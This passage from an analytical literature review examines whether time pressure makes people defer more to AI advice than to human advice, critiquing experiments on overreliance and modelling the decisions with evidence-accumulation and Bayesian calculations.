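*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared showing people an AI's recommendation from the start with showing it only after they had given their own answer. Some participants had a mixture of the two, and some had no AI. Participants played doctors to sick aliens and had to work out the best medicine for each one from its symptoms and its own set of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also gave an intermediate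 symptom as its reason, which participants could check.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with timers in alternate blocks. One timer counted down the block, and the other showed a suggested limit of 60 seconds per alien. Swaroop and colleagues count an answer as overreliance when it matches a machine recommendation that was wrong or inferior. Among people who saw the machine's recommendation from the start, overreliance rose from 0.51 to 0.56, a change that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

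The design probably hid part of the effect, because people who had worked through a timed block kept up the faster pace in later blocks without timers. For the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues recruited another 316 people and gave each a single 20-minute block, either with timers or without.

| Second experiment | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers | Accuracy, no timers | Accuracy, timers | Seconds per alien, no timers | Seconds per alien, timers |
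|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 |
| Advice first | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 |
| Advice after own answer | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 |
| Mixture | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 |

This time the timers raised overreliance by 18 points when the advice came first (p = 0.008), and by 8 points when it came after people had given their own answer. This is weak evidence that answering first reduces the effect of a deadline, because the difference between the two rises is 10 points, with a standard error of about 8.5 (calculated from the published figures).

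The measure also doesn't account for how often people choose the inferior medicine without an AI. They presumably do so more often in a hurry, since the timers cut unaided accuracy from 0.66 to 0.51. Some of the added "overreliance" may therefore be people independently making the same mistake as the AI.

The extra overreliance did little damage, whatever its source. People who saw the advice first nearly halved their time per alien, lost only 3 points of accuracy, and still scored slightly above the 0.70 that the AI would have scored alone. People without an AI sped up by a similar amount and lost 15 points. The damage was greater for people who overrelied most. In the group with a mixture of arrangements, they scored about 55% on hard, timed puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it.

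Swaroop and colleagues expected the advice-first result because of anchoring, people's tendency to start from the first figure or answer they see and adjust away from it. Adjusting takes effort, and people who are short of time stop sooner. If this is right, a deadline keeps people closer to the first answer, so they defer more when the machine's answer comes first and may keep their own when they have already committed to one.

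Earlier work by Cao and colleagues, as summarised by Swaroop and colleagues, fits this account fairly well. People always answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then reconsider, and the researchers shortened these two stages separately. Giving people less time before their first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, but giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced it. An experiment that puts one countdown over both stages could therefore show an increase, a decrease or no change in reliance, depending on the stage in which people felt rushed.

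The luggage-screening experiments also varied whether people saw the aid's advice before or after inspecting the image. When the advice came first, the 4.5-second limit hurt performance with or without the aid, but when it came after people's own inspection, the limit hurt only those working alone. Advice that comes last can perhaps make up for what a rushed inspection missed. These results measure performance, though, which can improve either because people defer more or because they defer to the right advice.

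Physicians who read ECGs are in the advice-first arrangement, the one in which a deadline raised overreliance most clearly.

### Advice that takes time to read

A rushed person may skip an AI's explanation first, because it takes longer to read than a short verdict. Haduong and Smith (2025), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, varied both the pressure and the explanation. Their 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict, and then confirmed or changed their answer. People are barely better than chance at this task, and Haduong and Smith chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half.

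Every participant worked through eight reviews in each of three pressure conditions. In the baseline condition, they earned $0.50 for each correct answer. In the payment condition, they also lost $0.80 for each wrong answer. In the time condition, they earned the $0.50 only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. One group saw only the verdict, a second also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it, and a third read a short justification written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT could produce a justification for either verdict on the same review, so a fluent justification was not evidence that the verdict was right.

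Haduong and Smith measured how often people corrected a wrong initial answer after correct advice, and how often they kept a right one after wrong advice. With the time limit, both rates fell in the two groups that had explanations, and the drop was statistically significant for those who read ChatGPT's justifications.

Haduong and Smith conclude that time pressure made people rely more on the AI, but the two measures do not quite support this. If hurried people had simply deferred more, they would have kept fewer of their right answers when the advice was wrong, but also corrected more of their wrong answers when it was right. Instead they corrected fewer, so they seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. One participant did describe simple deference, saying they just went along with the AI when the timer was running and checked for typos the rest of the time.

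The individual scores are also very rough. Each participant saw four correct and four incorrect verdicts under each kind of pressure and was initially right about half the time, so each share is based on about two reviews per person. The accuracy figures are even harder to use, because the paper's appendix gives identical numbers for all three explanation groups while its main text reports significant differences between them.

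The time limit was mild, since it allowed 30 seconds per review and participants took about that long without it. With the timer running, they took about 20 seconds, leaving a third of their time unused. The threat of losing money slowed participants down. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their overall accuracy barely changed and they were not much better at judging the AI.

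ChatGPT's justifications had improved both measures in the baseline condition, and the improvement disappeared under the time limit. One explanation is that people need time to read a justification and compare it with the review. (Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested whether showing more of an aid's reasoning can offset a deadline.)

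### When people have to ask for the advice

In most of these experiments, the advice appears whether people want it or not. But people have to ask a chatbot for advice, which takes time. In the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants a set of reasoning puzzles and let them decide whether to use ChatGPT.

The seven puzzles came from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the intuitive wrong answer to others, at random, with a short rationale each time.

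Study 1 had no deadline. Of its 359 participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot, which they opened on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its faulty ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was faulty. These two figures include puzzles on which they never opened it.

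Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 79.8% overstates how often faulty advice misled people, because the faulty answers were mistakes that people tend to make unaided. The comparison with people working alone gives a better estimate. Faulty advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all puzzles, but people opened the chatbot on only 52.8% of the puzzles with faulty advice. If an unopened chatbot did no harm, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where they opened it. At that rate, faulty advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in about a third of the cases where people followed it, and in the rest they would probably have been wrong anyway.

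The participants did not seem to notice the problem. Those with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for those without it, and their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of faulty answers increased. Participants were more likely to follow the chatbot when it was wrong if they said they trusted AI more, and less likely if they did better on a short test of reasoning ability.

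Shaw and Nave added the deadline in Study 2. The 485 participants could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, randomly placed, which they had to solve alone. Of these participants, 228 had a 30-second countdown on each puzzle and 257 had no time limit. Shaw and Nave also divided participants into those who opened the chatbot at least twice (315) and those who opened it once or never (170).

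| Study 2 | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles on which people opened the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Correct advice followed, once opened | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Faulty advice followed, once opened | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Correct answers on the puzzle without a chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct answers, frequent users, correct advice | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Correct answers, frequent users, faulty advice | 20.4% | 12.1% |
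| Correct answers, people who rarely or never opened it | 51.5% | 34.0% |

The table shows that people opened the chatbot slightly less often under the deadline. When they did open it, they followed its correct answers less often and its faulty answers about as often as without the deadline. Multiplying the rates gives the share of all puzzles on which people both opened the chatbot and followed its answer, which fell from about 43% to 34% for correct advice and from about 40% to 36% for faulty advice.

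The deadline seems to have reduced the following of correct advice more than the following of faulty advice, which would be another loss of discrimination like the one in Haduong and Smith's experiment. But the difference was not statistically reliable (p = 0.102). Shaw and Nave put the ratio of the two effects, measured in odds, at 0.61, with a margin of error from 0.34 to 1.10. (The interaction they tested is between the deadline and the *correctness* of the advice. It has no bearing on the label-by-deadline interaction, since no participant received advice from a person.)

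Timeouts make the follow rates even harder to interpret. Shaw and Nave scored a puzzle as wrong if the participant ran out of time, so someone who read a correct answer from the chatbot but failed to enter it in time would count as not having followed it. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that people under the limit ran out of time on 10% of the puzzles where they opened the chatbot, and that every timeout counted as not following. On the puzzles they did answer, they would then have followed 75% of correct advice and 80% of faulty advice. Without a limit, people followed 74.6% of faulty advice, so the deadline would have made them defer to it more. If timeouts on faulty puzzles counted as following instead, the 80% would become 69%, and they would have deferred less. The published rates are compatible with either conclusion.

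The same scoring affects accuracy. Frequent users' accuracy on faulty puzzles fell from 20.4% to 12.1% under the deadline. Some of them may have run out of time, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean they became more gullible.

Shaw and Nave also conclude that a correct chatbot reduces the effect of time pressure. Under the time limit, accuracy fell by about 9 points among frequent users with correct advice and by more than 17 among people who rarely or never opened the chatbot. But participants chose how often to use the chatbot, and the limit may have influenced who opened it a second time. The preprint's pooled analysis of all its experiments does not depend on this grouping. In that analysis, a correct chatbot made people far more accurate with or without the limit, but time pressure lowered accuracy by an average of 13.5 points both without the chatbot and with a correct one.

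Trust in AI predicted who used the chatbot and who followed it, as in Study 1, and the deadline did not measurably change either relationship. (A third study, which paid people for correct answers and told them when they were wrong, reduced the following of faulty advice without eliminating it.)

A missile-planning experiment with optional advice gave a different result. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants match missiles to missions, tightened the time requirements towards the end, and counted how often participants used an automated planner. Participants used it significantly more often under time pressure, but their overall strategies did not change detectably.

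The time it takes to ask may explain the difference, because a deadline favours whatever is fastest. An automated planner can save time by taking over a laborious part of matching many missiles to many missions. Shaw and Nave's participants had to put a short puzzle to a chatbot, wait for the reply, read the rationale and type in an answer, all within 30 seconds. For many of them, an intuitive guess must have been quicker.

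Differences in how quickly advice arrives could also distort a comparison between machine and human advice. A computer's reading of an ECG is available immediately, while a second opinion from a cardiologist may require a phone call. A physician with ten minutes to read the tracing may use the machine and skip the call, even if she would give both opinions equal weight. This would look like a growing preference for machines. To rule out this effect, researchers have to deliver the same advice equally fast under both labels.

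## Experiments that vary both the label and the time available

Few experiments have varied both the label and the deadline. Two that did come from student theses, each with just over 70 participants, and neither clearly supports the hypothesis. Theses usually get less scrutiny than journal articles, so these results deserve modest weight.

### Weak and strong advice from an AI or a person

In *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Van Rossum (2025) had 74 people judge images that resembled QR codes. Each person received advice from either an AI or a human advisor. The advice was right 60% of the time in some parts of the experiment and 80% in others. Participants sometimes had enough time and were sometimes under time pressure.

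Van Rossum analysed the answers and response times with a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a process of gradually gathering evidence for one answer or the other. The advice mainly changed the model's starting point, which represents how far a person leans towards agreeing or disagreeing before examining the image.

People with enough time leaned against the AI's advice when it was right only 60% of the time. Time pressure reduced this tendency but did not make people rely more on the AI's better advice. With a human advisor, time pressure increased agreement only when the advice was right 80% of the time.

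Invented numbers with the same pattern make this easier to follow. Positive numbers are a lean towards agreeing, and negative numbers a lean towards disagreeing:

| Advisor | Enough time | Time pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, right 60% of the time | −12 | −2 | +10 |
| Human, right 60% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI, right 80% of the time | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Human, right 80% of the time | +10 | +20 | +10 |

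For the weaker advice, the deadline raises agreement with the AI by 10 more than it raises agreement with the human, so the label-by-deadline interaction is positive. But hurried people still agree with the AI slightly less than with the equally accurate human (−2), and they don't favour the AI in any other row either. Time pressure has therefore reduced aversion to the AI without creating appreciation.

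For the better advice, the interaction has the opposite sign, because the deadline makes people follow advice labelled as human more often but doesn't change how often they follow advice labelled as AI. An experiment that mixed both kinds of advice and reported only the average would show no interaction.

The aversion that faded was unwarranted. The advice was right 60% of the time, so people had no reason to be biased against it before looking at the image. Van Rossum concludes that people penalise an AI more harshly than a human for its errors, as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict. In this task, time pressure seems to have made people judge the AI's advice more fairly.

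This pattern depends on several comparisons among 74 people, or about 37 per advisor if the groups were equal. A significant change under one label and a non-significant change under the other do not establish that the two changes differ, which requires a direct test of the difference between them. The first change could be just large enough to reach significance and the second just too small. The research methods blog Data Colada lists this among the reasons so many small studies appear to find interactions. Van Rossum does report that the source of the advice altered the biases, but a replication would have to confirm the detailed pattern before anyone relied on it.

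### ChatGPT in a trust game

*Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, found no effect of the label, the deadline or the two together. The 71 participants played a simplified trust game. In each round they saw another player's last three moves and decided whether to trust that player by going in or to stay out. They also saw a recommendation, falsely credited to either ChatGPT or another participant.

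Each participant made eight decisions in each of the four combinations of label and timer, for a total of 2,272 decisions. The estimated follow rate was between 41% and 42% in every combination. The odds ratio for the interaction was 1.05 (1 would mean no interaction), with a margin of error from 0.75 to 1.46. At follow rates near 41%, this margin allows for an interaction of roughly 7 to 9 percentage points in either direction. Voorter's data are therefore evidence against an interaction as large as the 15 points in the invented example at the start, but not against a small one.

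Participants may have deferred too little for the label or the timer to make much difference. The game had only two options, so a follow rate below one half suggests that the advice had little influence on them. If they mostly ignored the advice, its label would hardly matter.

The time pressure may also have been mild. In each round, the advice appeared two seconds after the other player's history, and people had to wait another two seconds before they could answer. Even with a timer running, they had at least four seconds to think about three past moves.

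The timed block always came second. Voorter fixed the order so that a timed block would not affect an untimed one after it, as happened in the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues. But the fixed order mixes the effect of the timer with the effects of practice and boredom. If practice made people follow advice less and the timer made them follow it more, the two effects could cancel out. This is less of a problem for the interaction between label and timer than for the timer's average effect, because practice could distort the interaction only if it changed people's use of ChatGPT's advice and human advice by different amounts.

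The final sample was also narrow and fell short of the minimum of 104 participants that Voorter had planned. Of the 71 people in it, 64 were women, 69 were aged 18 to 24, and most were psychology students taking part for course credit. Their human advisor was supposedly a fellow participant, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to advice from a human expert. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), whose game Voorter simplified, found that people followed ChatGPT more often than human experts. Participants in that study also read ChatGPT's reasons, whereas Voorter's saw only a recommendation.

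A published experiment by Yang and colleagues (2025) seems more favourable to the hypothesis. According to Voorter, they found that time pressure increased both trust in an algorithm and the use of an AI's advice, while cognitive load (extra demands on memory or attention) had no effect on trust in the algorithm. This supports the hypothesis only if time pressure increased the use of AI advice more than the use of human advice.

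These three experiments are not all the direct evidence. Two theses from Rotterdam also deal with time pressure and algorithmic advice. Kikken's *Advice utilization under stress* (2021) compares algorithmic advice with advice from human experts, and Cai's *Algorithm Aversion in the Audit Setting* (2024) looks at auditing. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) varied the label but prompted everyone to answer faster, so its experiments have no unhurried group for comparison.

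### Risk and workload instead of a deadline

Two older experiments set human advice against machine advice in a military task and looked at risk or workload. Their results conflict.

In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, Lyons and Stokes (2011) had 40 people choose routes for a convoy under a low, moderate or high risk of attack. A human aid gave explicit guidance, and an automated map supplied its own information about the routes. Participants followed the human aid less when the risk was high, which Lyons and Stokes take as a sign that participants relied more on the automation. Participants' stated intentions to rely on the human or the automation did not differ.

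*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) tested 126 students on a version of this task, with one choice each. The map showed enemy territory and past bombing sites, which favoured one of three routes without naming it. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended a second route, and neither source supported the third. The students then rated how risky the situation seemed, how demanding the task was, and how much they trusted each source.

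Students who saw more risk trusted the human more, and students who reported a heavier workload trusted the automation less. Both associations were modest (standardised coefficients of 0.23 and −0.25). But in a second paper on the same experiment, *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, Pearson, Welk and colleagues report that neither risk nor workload was significantly related to which source's route the students chose.

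The two experiments disagree partly because they measured different things. Lyons and Stokes varied the risk and recorded choices, while the clearest results from Pearson and colleagues concern stated trust, which is only loosely related to deference. Pearson and colleagues also collected their risk and workload ratings after the decision, so cause and effect could run the other way. For example, a student might have rated the situation as riskier because they believed the officer's warnings.

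Both experiments have other weaknesses. Pearson and colleagues criticise the earlier one for its small sample and suspect that the human aid's recommendations varied in consistency between scenarios, which could itself have changed how much people relied on him. Their own workload questionnaire was unreliable (its internal consistency was 0.49, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7). Their two papers also attach the same averages to different questionnaires. One reports 31.1 as the average trust in the automation, and the other as the average trust in the human.

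Even without these problems, neither experiment would isolate the effect of a machine label, because the human and the map gave different information.

People who rely less on the human aid do not necessarily rely more on the machine. *Leading the Convoy* compares the 126 students with 29 members of US special operations forces who did the same task. The soldiers were significantly more likely to choose the route that neither source recommended. People with relevant training may respond to conflicting advice by rejecting both sources, which an experiment can detect only if it offers a third option.

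Risk is also a poor substitute for a deadline. Higher risk makes a mistake more serious, which gives people a reason to take longer and check the advice. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, the threat of losing money slowed people down. A deadline takes away time to check without making a mistake any more or less serious. A physician might study an ECG more carefully when the patient looks very ill, but rush it when other patients are waiting.

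Workload is closer to time pressure, but either can be high without the other. The students in the convoy task reported how demanding it felt, but they had no time limit. Pearson and colleagues suggest that students with a heavy workload trusted the map less because judging whether a machine is reliable itself takes effort. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, a deadline might also reduce trust, which would count against the hypothesis.

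### How many people an interaction needs

Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, works out how much larger a sample an interaction needs than an average effect. Suppose N people are spread evenly over the four combinations of label and deadline, and each gives one answer. The average effect of the deadline compares one half of the sample with the other. The interaction compares four quarters, and each quarter adds its own sampling error. If σ is the typical spread of individual answers, the standard errors are

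$$\text{average effect: }\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}\qquad\text{interaction: }\sqrt{4\times\frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}}=\frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The interaction's standard error is twice as large. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, halving one takes four times as many people. An interaction therefore needs four times the sample of an average effect of equal size, and a smaller interaction needs more still. The table applies Gelman's examples to deadlines and labels:

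| Rise under deadline, human label | Rise under deadline, machine label | Average effect | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 40 points | 20 | 40 | Same |
| 10 points | 30 points | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 15 points | 25 points | 20 | 10 | 16 times |

In the top row, a deadline affects only deference to machine-labelled advice. An experiment could detect this pattern fairly easily, but it isn't very plausible, since hurried people have reasons to use advice under either label. The bottom row seems more plausible, with a deadline raising deference under both labels but somewhat more under the machine label.

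An aversion to AI advice that fades under time pressure is also hard to confirm, because doing so takes a large sample. Suppose 100 people are enough to detect the aversion when nobody is in a hurry. By Data Colada's calculation, an experiment would need about 400 people to show that a deadline removes it completely, and about 800 to show that a deadline reduces it by 70%.

Researchers often recruit far fewer participants than they need to test an interaction. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 recent studies from influential psychology journals and found that the median study had an 18% chance of detecting an interaction of typical size.

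Small samples can also make an interaction look too large. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting an average effect has only about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. In Gelman's simulation of this case, the statistically significant estimates averaged more than three times the true value, because only an unusually large estimate could reach significance. If a small experiment reports a significant label-by-deadline interaction, the true interaction is probably smaller than the estimate.

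Both theses collected many decisions from each person, which makes their estimates much more precise. The margin of error on Voorter's interaction is about as narrow as if 2,272 people had made one decision each. This assumes, as Voorter's statistical model does, that the label and the timer affect everyone equally. If some people respond much more strongly than others, the true margin is wider, and only recruiting more people would narrow it.

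If the label-by-deadline interaction were about 0.04 on the weight-of-advice scale, similar to the interaction with difficulty that Bogert and colleagues found, each participant would need to make repeated decisions. With only one answer per person, and answers as varied as those in the first experiment by Logg and colleagues, a study would need about 10,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the interaction.

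## How time pressure changes the decision to accept advice

Researchers can learn more from a small group of participants if they record response times as well as choices. A physician who agrees with the ECG software after half a second probably decided differently from one who takes ten seconds. Evidence-accumulation models, such as the one van Rossum used, combine choices and response times to estimate what changed in the decision. In these models, a deadline could increase deference in several ways, most of which do not favour machine advice over other advice.

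### Gathering evidence up to a threshold

*An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) explains a version of these models in which each possible answer has its own running total of evidence. The first total to reach its threshold determines the response. For a physician looking at a tracing marked "Normal ECG", one total would hold the evidence for accepting the reading and another the evidence for rejecting it.

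The starting point is the size of a total before she examines the tracing. If she expects the software to be right, the total for accepting starts higher. The rate is how fast the evidence builds up, which depends on how clear the tracing is. The decision threshold is how much evidence she requires before responding, and it is higher when she is being cautious. Non-decision time, written t₀, covers seeing the tracing and making the response. Leaving out random variation, the time she takes is

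$$\text{response time}=t_0+\frac{\text{threshold}-\text{start}}{\text{rate}}$$

Suppose that t₀ is 0.16 seconds, evidence builds up at 4 units per second, and her threshold for accepting a colleague's reading is 3.5 units above her starting point. She will respond after 0.16 + 3.5/4, or about 1.04 seconds. If a machine label makes her more cautious and raises the threshold to 3.9 units, she will take about 1.14 seconds. If she must answer within 0.66 seconds, however, she has only half a second to gather evidence, which is enough for 2 units. She then has to lower both thresholds to 2 units, so the label no longer affects how long she takes.

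Lower thresholds reduce accuracy, because a small amount of evidence is more likely to be misleading. In *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans* (Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis, 2016), 21 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, sometimes with a heavy fine for answering later than 1.4 seconds. The fine cut the median response time from 1.19 to 0.70 seconds and accuracy from 86.8% to 77.8%.

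People also seemed to require less evidence as the deadline approached. Murphy and colleagues estimated that answers given right at the deadline were correct about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. This may still be a sensible policy. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014) argue in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* that someone rewarded only for correct answers given in time should lower their evidence threshold during each decision, to respond before time runs out. A person still undecided near the deadline may therefore accept or reject advice on almost no evidence.

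According to *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks*, several experiments have found that speed pressure changes the rate at which people gather evidence, and sometimes the non-decision time, as well as their thresholds. The simple account, in which a deadline only lowers thresholds, is still a useful approximation.

### Extra caution about AI advice

The numbers in the example above are close to those that van Maanen and colleagues estimated from judgments of X-rays. In their first experiment, 46 online participants saw 196 X-rays of limbs twice each, once with advice credited to an AI and once with advice credited to other participants. Half of the X-rays showed a fracture, and the advice was right about 65% of the time. Participants pressed one key to agree with the advice and another to disagree.

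Participants took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to advice labelled as coming from an AI than to advice labelled as coming from other participants. They followed 82% of correct advice and 26% of wrong advice, with no detectable difference between the labels. In the model, the delay came from higher thresholds for AI advice. For correct advice, the estimated probability was 99% that people required more evidence to agree with the AI than with other participants, and 82% that they required more to disagree.

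Van Maanen and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but it is an unusual kind, because people who need more evidence before accepting *or* rejecting advice are checking it more carefully and may not follow it less. Van Maanen and colleagues also raise the possibility that people do this because they think the AI's advice is valuable and that misjudging it would have bad consequences.

In the second experiment, the human advice supposedly came from trained radiologists. Another 46 participants were 47 milliseconds slower with the AI's advice than with the radiologists'. They also agreed with the AI slightly less often when it correctly said that a bone was not broken (88%, against 92% for the radiologists). The evidence for higher thresholds was much weaker this time. The probability that people required more evidence with the AI's advice ranged from 31% to 83%, depending on the response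 and whether the advice was correct, and 50% would mean no evidence either way.

The model also separates thresholds from starting points less well than it seems to. In both experiments, people had a head start towards agreeing, whatever the source of the advice. This head start should be the same for correct and wrong advice, because people have it before they examine the image. Yet in the first experiment, with the human label, the estimated difference between the evidence needed to agree and to disagree was 0.17 units for correct advice and 1.85 for wrong advice. Van Maanen and colleagues expected a small estimate for correct advice because people judged it quickly and accurately, which makes thresholds hard to measure. Even so, the estimated head start may include something that happens while people are looking at the image.

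### What happens to that caution under a deadline

One unconfirmed hypothesis is that if people are averse to AI advice only because they check it more carefully, a deadline could remove the aversion by preventing the extra checking. The deadline would not need to make people prefer machines.

Showing what it implies for follow rates requires a model with random noise. In the diffusion model, which van Rossum used, a single total drifts between a threshold for agreeing and a threshold for disagreeing. Suppose the thresholds are *a* apart, the total starts at a distance *z* from the disagree threshold, it drifts towards agreeing at an average rate *v*, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time. Then

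$$P(\text{agree})=\frac{1-e^{-2vz}}{1-e^{-2va}}$$

In this invented example, the drift is 1 when the advice is correct and −1 when it is wrong, and people always start 0.2 from the midpoint, on the side of agreeing. The thresholds are 2 apart for human advice and 2.4 apart for machine advice. A deadline reduces both distances to 1.

| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
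| Human label, no deadline | 93% | 19% |
| Machine label, no deadline | 95% | 13% |
| Human label, deadline | 87% | 48% |
| Machine label, deadline | 87% | 48% |

In this example, people without a deadline are more cautious about machine-labelled advice, which makes them slightly better at telling correct machine advice from wrong. The deadline makes them worse at this under both labels. The rate at which they follow wrong advice rises by 29 points under the human label and 35 under the machine label, so the label-by-deadline interaction is positive, at about 6 points. The interaction is positive because the deadline removes the extra caution toward the machine, and hurried people treat the two sources identically. Van Rossum found a similar pattern for weaker advice, in which aversion to the AI faded without turning into a clear preference. In van Rossum's model, however, the change was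 mainly in the starting point.

The aversion disappears here only because the deadline brings the two thresholds to the same level. If it halved both distances instead, to 1 and 1.2, hurried people would follow 48% of wrong human advice and 39% of wrong machine advice, a larger gap than without a deadline. Van Maanen and colleagues' participants received messages, after an unpredictable delay, telling them to respond faster. They were still more cautious about the AI under this mild pressure. A stricter deadline might remove this extra caution, but no experiment has yet measured how thresholds for the two labels change as time runs short.

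### A head start matters more in a hurry

In the example, people follow wrong advice more than twice as often under the deadline because they start out leaning towards agreement. A fixed head start covers a larger share of the distance when the thresholds are close together. Chen and Krajbich (2018) used this idea in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* to explain decisions about money. They asked 102 people to make 200 choices between an option that paid them more and one that paid a stranger more. People who were generous with unlimited time became more generous when they had to choose within two seconds, and selfish people became more selfish.

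Chen and Krajbich concluded that the two groups differed in their starting points as well as in how fast they gathered evidence. If the groups had differed only in speed, a deadline should have made their choices more random and therefore more alike. Each person's starting point, estimated by fitting the model to choices made without a time limit, matched the direction in which that person shifted under pressure.

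A deadline should increase agreement with any advisor people are inclined to believe. Van Maanen and colleagues found that people's initial bias towards agreeing was between 5 and 30 times larger than the effect of the label. They saw no sign that this bias differed between AI and human advice. These results suggest that time pressure would increase deference to both by about the same amount.

The hypothesis about hurried people and machines would hold in full if a machine label gave advice a larger head start than a human label does. Suppose half the advice is wrong, the thresholds are 2 apart for both labels, and people start 0.1 closer to agreeing when the advice is labelled as a machine's. Without a deadline, they follow 59% of machine advice and 56% of human advice. With a deadline that narrows the distance between thresholds to 1, they follow 77% and 67%, so the gap grows from about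 3 points to about 10.

The label might instead affect the rate at which people gather evidence. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) reached this conclusion in *A race to belief* after asking 102 Colombian students whether they would rather consult an AI or a person in 30 hypothetical situations. Evidence built up quickly in favour of the AI in factual situations and more slowly in favour of the person in social ones. The estimated starting point was close to neutral.

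This conflicts with the findings on X-rays, but the two studies examined different decisions. The students chose whom to consult without seeing any advice, whereas van Maanen and colleagues' participants decided whether to accept advice they were shown. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas also let the rate and the threshold differ between situations but estimated a single starting point, so their model could not have detected an initial lean towards the AI in factual situations and towards the person in social ones.

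If the label affects the drift rate, a deadline should not amplify its effect, because a difference in rates has less time to influence the decision. In the same example, adding 0.2 to the drift towards agreeing with the machine gives the machine an advantage of about 4 points without a deadline and 3 with one.

### When it makes sense to defer

So far the deadline has increased deference as a side effect of hurried thinking, but a hurried person may also have a good reason to defer. Suppose a physician and an advisor each answer the same yes-or-no question. She is right with probability *s* and the advisor with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the advisor is

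$$P(\text{advisor right}\mid\text{disagreement})=\frac{q(1-s)}{q(1-s)+s(1-q)}$$

When a person and an advisor disagree on a yes-or-no question, the advisor is more likely to be right exactly when its accuracy, *q*, is greater than the person's, *s*. Suppose an advisor is right 75% of the time, an unhurried physician is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, the chance that the advisor is right is 0.1125 / 0.325, or about 35%, so she should keep her own answer. If a deadline cuts her accuracy to 65%, the chance rises to 0.2625 / 0.425, or about 62%, and she should switch, even though the advisor's accuracy hasn't changed.

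Time pressure can lower people's accuracy enough that an advisor becomes more likely than they are to be right when the two disagree. In the dot-motion experiment by Murphy and colleagues, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 77.8% under time pressure. An advisor who was right 82% of the time would have been right in 41% of disagreements with an average unhurried participant and 57% with an average hurried one.

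The hurried physician should still switch when *q* is greater than *s* if she and her advisor tend to make the same mistakes, although the percentages change. Suppose they are both right on 60% of cases, the advisor alone is right on 15%, and she alone is right on 5%. The advisor is then right in three quarters of their disagreements. These figures are averages, so she may still have good reason to keep her answer when she is sure about a particular tracing.

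This calculation is the same whether the advisor is a person or a machine. A colleague who is right 75% of the time deserves as much deference as software with the same accuracy, and a deadline on the physician's own decision raises the value of both equally. The machine gains an advantage only if she thinks her colleague is rushed too. If she believes the colleague's accuracy has also fallen to 65%, the two of them are equally likely to be right when they disagree, while the software is still right in 62% of its disagreements with her.

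The belief that time pressure affects human advisers but not machines would often be reasonable. ECG software produces its reading almost at once however busy the department is, while a colleague on the same shift may have just as many patients waiting. This belief could also affect experiments by accident. In van Maanen and colleagues' first experiment, the human advice supposedly came from people who had done a similar task. Participants told to hurry could easily have assumed that those people had been hurried too. An experiment with labels like these might find that a deadline shifts people towards machine-labelled advice even if they have no special regard for machines.

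In the crowd-counting experiments, harder pictures increased reliance on both other people and the algorithm, with a slightly larger increase for the algorithm. A similar comparison may explain this, since people may think that difficulty reduces other people's accuracy more than an algorithm's.

### Whether people compare accuracies

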